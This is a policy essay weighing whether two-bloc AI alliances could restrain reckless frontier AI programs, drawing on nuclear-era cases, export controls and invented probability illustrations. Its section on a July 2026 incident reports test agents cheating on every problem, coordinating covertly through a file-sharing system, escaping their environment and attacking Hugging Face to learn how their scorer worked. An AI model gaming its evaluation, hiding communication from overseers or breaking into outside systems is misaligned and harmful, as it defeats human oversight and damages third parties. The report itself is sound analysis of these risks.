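Hatz collects the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do most of the development, software is hard to detect, and people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Several differences between the two technologies affect whether an alliance leader could restrain an ally.

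| | Nuclear weapons program | Frontier AI project |
|---|---|---|
| What a supplier can withhold | Reactor fuel, reprocessing plants, centrifuge parts | Chips, rented computing, access to models |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |
| What outsiders can see | Plants that few countries have a commercial reason to own | Data centers, which look the same whether or not the developer is careful |
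| Who runs it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Time from start to danger | Years | Months |
| When it becomes dangerous | Once there is a weapon, or material for one | Possibly during testing |

Private control of AI would make the alliance leader's task harder. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, by Segal's figures, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal thinks the leading companies understand the technology better than their regulators do. If an ally had such a company, the leader would have to persuade the ally's government to control a business it might not fully understand.

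### Dependence

The condition that AI allies meet best is dependence on the two leaders. According to Segal, American developers produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and European developers 3. If AI systems start to speed up AI research, Segal thinks the middle powers may never catch up. They would then depend on the leaders even more than South Korea depended on the United States.

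But a country that far behind has little frontier AI, so the leaders would have the most control over the countries that could do the least harm. An ally becomes dangerous as it approaches the frontier, and by then it may have enough of its own chips and researchers to resist pressure, much as West Germany had its own nuclear industry.

An ally could also become dangerous while still well behind the leaders, if dangerous abilities get cheaper. Suppose that this year only the two leaders can afford to build a model that can attack computer networks. An ally that builds an equally capable model two years later could carry out the same attacks, even though it would still trail the leaders.

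In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. China had only about a fifth of America's computing performance in May 2025, which suggests that a developer with far fewer chips can match a given model fairly soon. Finke adds that a ceiling on training compute would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would let developers do more with the same chips. A supply of chips that is safe to sell an ally one year might be enough for a dangerous model a few years later.

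### Early detection and checking

Large training runs are hard to hide. In 2024, Belfield estimated that the largest run possible by 2030 would need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large for a government to keep secret. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agree that outsiders can probably see a good deal while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

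However, a leader who can see a data center cannot tell from that whether its owner is reckless. In 1975 American officials objected to any reprocessing plant in South Korea, so they only had to know whether one was there. Belfield explains that regulators use training compute as a stand-in for danger because they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, or even released. To judge an ally's safeguards, a leader would need people inside the developer's offices who could examine its tests and monitoring.

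Allies might accept intrusive inspections more readily than rivals would. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Taiwan gave American specialists that kind of access, and they still needed an informant. It is hard to imagine China allowing the same access.

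A leader would also have to move quickly. Finke cites a plan to build a gigawatt-scale data center in 12 months, the fastest planned, and says the fastest frontier facility finished so far took about four. Training takes some months more. The United States got firm evidence of South Korea's weapons program in November 1974 and needed 14 months to get the French plant cancelled. An AI project could be finished before a dispute that long was settled. A leader would do better to settle its terms before it sells the chips, and export licenses would let it do that.

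### Supplier cooperation and copied models

In a two-bloc world, an ally always has at least one alternative supplier, the leader of the other bloc. North Korea could turn to China when it quarreled with the Soviet Union, and Romania bought Canadian reactors. An ally under pressure to restrain its AI development could switch sides or threaten to, unless the two leaders had agreed not to exploit each other's disputes with allies.

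Rivalry makes such an agreement harder to reach. In June 2026, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* warned that American limits on releasing and exporting models could let Chinese companies win foreign markets. A threat to withhold chips should be more effective than a threat to withhold models, because chips are harder to replace.

Copying weakens restraint further, although Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls on published models can still work at the right chokepoints. A developer can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and gain some of that model's abilities without having its weights. Secrecy may not help for long either. Hatz describes a 2022 study by Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that key AI ideas would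 leak even under wartime security, leaving rivals close behind.

Stopping an AI project after training would achieve less than closing Taiwan's plant did. Taiwan could not have quickly rebuilt the plant it filled with concrete, but an ally that agreed to delete a model could keep a hidden copy. The alliance leader could still limit how widely the ally ran the copy, because that takes chips, but it could never be sure the model was gone.

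### A leader that wants its allies to hurry

Some leaders in the nuclear cases had reasons to help or tolerate an ally's program. Khrushchev needed Mao's support and Reagan needed Pakistan's territory. A leader in an AI race might want its allies' electricity, data centers and researchers, and might urge them to move faster. The United States was already encouraging its partners to adopt "pro-growth" regulation in June 2026.

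McNamara (2024) writes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that strict safety rules might make the United States lose its lead in AI, and that its government will find the military advantages expected from that lead hard to give up. Miles Brundage argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that rivalry pushes both companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and says this is already visible among companies. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, is less worried about speed and thinks a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do would be more dangerous than a fast, open race. But she is concerned about governments miscalculating, while Brundage's concerns include accidents, so a fast, open race could make miscalculation less likely and accidents more likely.

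Belfield also proposes a joint project led by the United States, in which allies and companies would train frontier models together at a few secure sites. He thinks it could be safer than separate projects run by large companies or individual governments. The United States would no longer have to restrain each ally's project separately, but any mistake in the joint project would affect the bloc's most capable models.

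### An illustration

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the world has six AI powers, and each has a 5 percent chance of starting a reckless program in any year. If all six are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26, or 26 percent

Now suppose that two of them become bloc leaders and the other four become their allies. The leaders stay at 5 percent, but they restrain the allies so well that each ally's chance falls to 1.5 percent. The chance of at least one reckless program is then

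1 − (0.95² × 0.985⁴) = 0.15, or 15 percent

The two-bloc world is clearly safer on these assumptions. But rivalry between the blocs could make the leaders take more risks, and if each leader's chance rises above about 11.6 percent, the two-bloc world is no longer safer. The leaders might also push their allies to hurry instead of restraining them.

| World | Each leader | Each other power | Chance of at least one reckless program in a year |
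|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar | None | 5% | 26% |
| Two-bloc, allies restrained | 5% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Two-bloc, leaders racing | 11.6% | 1.5% | 26% |
| Two-bloc, allies urged on | 5% | 8% | 35% |

These calculations assume that one power's recklessness does not make another's more likely, though in a race it probably would. In the extreme case, all six would be reckless in exactly the same years. The chance of at least one reckless program would then be 5 percent in either world, and restraining the allies would not reduce it, because the leaders would be reckless in those years anyway.

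The illustration also treats every reckless program as equally harmful. Suppose instead that the two strongest powers have most of the chips in both worlds, and that a reckless program in either would do ten times as much harm as one elsewhere. Counting the harm from a weaker power's program as 1, the average yearly harm is

- 2 × 0.05 × 10 + 4 × 0.05 × 1 = 1.2 in the multipolar world
- 2 × 0.05 × 10 + 4 × 0.015 × 1 = 1.06 in the two-bloc world

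Restraining the allies now reduces the average harm by only about 12 percent. An increase in the leaders' chance from 5 percent to just 5.7 percent would cancel that gain. This result does not assume independence.

### The break-in of July 2026

A serious and unusually well-documented loss of control over AI happened in the United States in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that use tools to do tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems so hard that some may have been impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to use an OpenAI file-sharing system as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms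 publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a method of cheating on every problem. The agents then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

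The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

The damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Forlini notes that a similar attack on a bank or hospital could be much worse. OpenAI reported that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never meant to release, and the company was running the agents without the safeguards it uses in its public products.

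A foreign government would have had little chance of detecting the attack before OpenAI did. Alliance restraint would also have been irrelevant, because the developer was in the leading state. OpenAI does not seem to be unusual. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and Segal names the American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation.

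The public knows about many of these incidents because outside investigators were allowed to look. Developers elsewhere may have had unreported accidents. Still, the United States and China have most of the world's frontier projects, so they are likely to have most of the serious accidents. The strongest objection to the two-bloc claim is therefore that restraining allies would do little about the largest source of danger, and a contest between the two countries could make it worse.

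### The order of June 2026

A month before the break-in, the US government had shown how quickly it could act against an American AI company. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the company had agreed to additional safeguards, and argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

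The United States never stopped an ally's nuclear program nearly that fast. But the order was not really aimed at careless development. RANE (2026) reports that Amazon had told the administration about a way around the safeguards on Mythos 5, and that the White House was worried about China's access to the model. The order left Americans free to use both models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had not explained its concern in detail, and said other public models could find the same minor software flaws.

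The government was also monitoring model releases, while the July attack came from inside a company's research program. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a July 8 report that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, the main phase of which began the same day.

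The legal basis for this kind of control is weak. An executive order of June 2 stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models, and Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block mandatory licensing unless a law supported it. The Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call the resulting controls a licensing system in all but name. The administration has not published its framework for reviewing models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, finds it unclear whether the framework would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. American restraint therefore depends heavily on what the president wants, and a president determined to win a race may want very little restraint. The allies have no formal say, even though their citizens lost access to two models for nearly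 three weeks.

### Domestic law

Domestic law can restrain a bloc leader's companies even when its president does not want to restrain them. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. The state says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. California wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each proven violation, which would matter little to OpenAI unless the court found a great many violations.

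OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a reasonable complaint, but it strengthens the case for rules that cover all the labs.

A lawsuit filed four months after an accident can only discourage the next one. A director of LawAI, a legal research group, has called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about models that companies use internally. The European Union already requires reports of serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the law defines such incidents for finished AI systems, not for the models inside them, so it might not cover a prototype like OpenAI's. Belfield proposes that regulators eventually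 approve the largest training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches.

Such laws could make American companies more careful, but they would do less to restrain a government that was itself racing to develop AI. Barnett and Scher consider a US government project to develop advanced AI before anyone else. They rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as low, but the risks of losing control of the AI and of war as high. Both work for MIRI, and less pessimistic researchers might consider the project less dangerous. Segal writes that in China the Communist Party is clearly in command of the technology companies. A Chinese province seems unlikely to sue one of them over a project the party wanted.

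### What allies could withhold

Allies could try to restrain the United States by refusing to sell it lithography machines or memory chips. This would slow the next generation of American AI chips but would not stop a model already in training. The threat would also be hard to believe coming from countries that rely on American protection.

No ally in the eight nuclear cases stopped its alliance leader's weapons program. West Germany used its bargaining power mostly to pay less for American troops.

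Allied leverage also conflicts with the rest of the two-bloc claim, because allies strong enough to restrain their leader would be harder for the leader to restrain. Each side could have some leverage over the other, since the United States controls chip designs and the Netherlands controls lithography, but allies that depended wholly on their leader could not refuse its demands.

### A bargain between the leaders

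The two leaders could instead restrain each other. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and will race only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back.

Another set of invented numbers shows how much trust matters. Suppose a leader values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, at 3 if it races alone, at 2 if both race, and at 0 if only its rival races. Let r be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4r on average, while racing is worth 3r + 2(1 − r), or r + 2. The leader should hold back only if

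4r > r + 2, which means r > 2/3

Both leaders would prefer no race, but each would still race if it thought the other was less than two-thirds likely to show restraint. Inspection could make restraint rational by raising that estimate above two thirds, even if neither leader's goals changed.

Katzke and Futerman rank restraint above racing because of three dangers. A government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive military advantage might attack before the rival finished its AI project. The winner might lose control of its own system. If it kept control, whoever ran the system could gain enough power to overwhelm a democracy. An alliance leader that thinks these dangers are exaggerated might most prefer to race while its rival holds back, and then it faces a prisoner's dilemma after all.

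They also think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, but Vaynman and Volpe's argument gives reason to doubt this. The July attack on Hugging Face supports that doubt, because the agents came from a company that sells AI to the public, and one of the models was about to become a product. Inspectors might recognize a separate government project, but they would find it much harder to identify dangerous work at a commercial developer.

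Enforcement would be weaker than inspection. Finke expects that a great power breaking an agreement to limit AI would mainly fear for its reputation, unless the other had some technical means of halting its data centers. Finke recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The NPT survived similar withdrawal rules, but a shared fear of nuclear war supported it. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what makes AI dangerous and what they would gain from restraint. An investigator of July's Hugging Face attack, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot." India's 1974 nuclear test similarly alarmed American officials, but the Hugging Face attack would have to alarm the Chinese government as well to prompt an agreement.

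Two bloc leaders could reach a bargain more easily than many independent powers could. Two governments have one relationship to manage, whereas six have fifteen, any of which could turn into a race. If the leaders did agree, each could use its influence over its allies to enforce the bargain, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the NPT. The best case for a two-bloc world therefore depends on such a bargain, because without one the leaders would be able to restrain their allies but would also have a reason to speed up their AI development.

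### Restraint without blocs

A multipolar world would still have some restraint, because suppliers can refuse a buyer that belongs to no bloc. Canada was not Italy's protector, but it made uranium sales to Italy conditional on Italy ratifying the NPT. The London suppliers' group also had members from both blocs. Vaynman and Volpe propose a similar "cartel" for AI, in which leading states and companies would enforce common standards. They intend it to make military AI recognizable, and they think companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing valuable markets. Suppliers could use the same method to require safety tests.

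Suppose, in the illustration, that suppliers working together cut the risk for each of the four weaker powers from 5 percent to 3 percent, while the two strongest stay at 5 percent. The chance of at least one reckless program falls from 26 percent to 20 percent. That drop is about half as large as in the two-bloc world, but the strongest powers would not have to form rival blocs.

Suppliers would still need someone to organize them. The United States did much of this in the 1970s, when some of the suppliers were allies that wanted its goodwill. Suppliers would also lose their leverage over any country that could make its own advanced chips. No country can currently do that alone, so an AI power could be politically independent of both leaders and still have to meet the conditions of the companies and governments that supply it.
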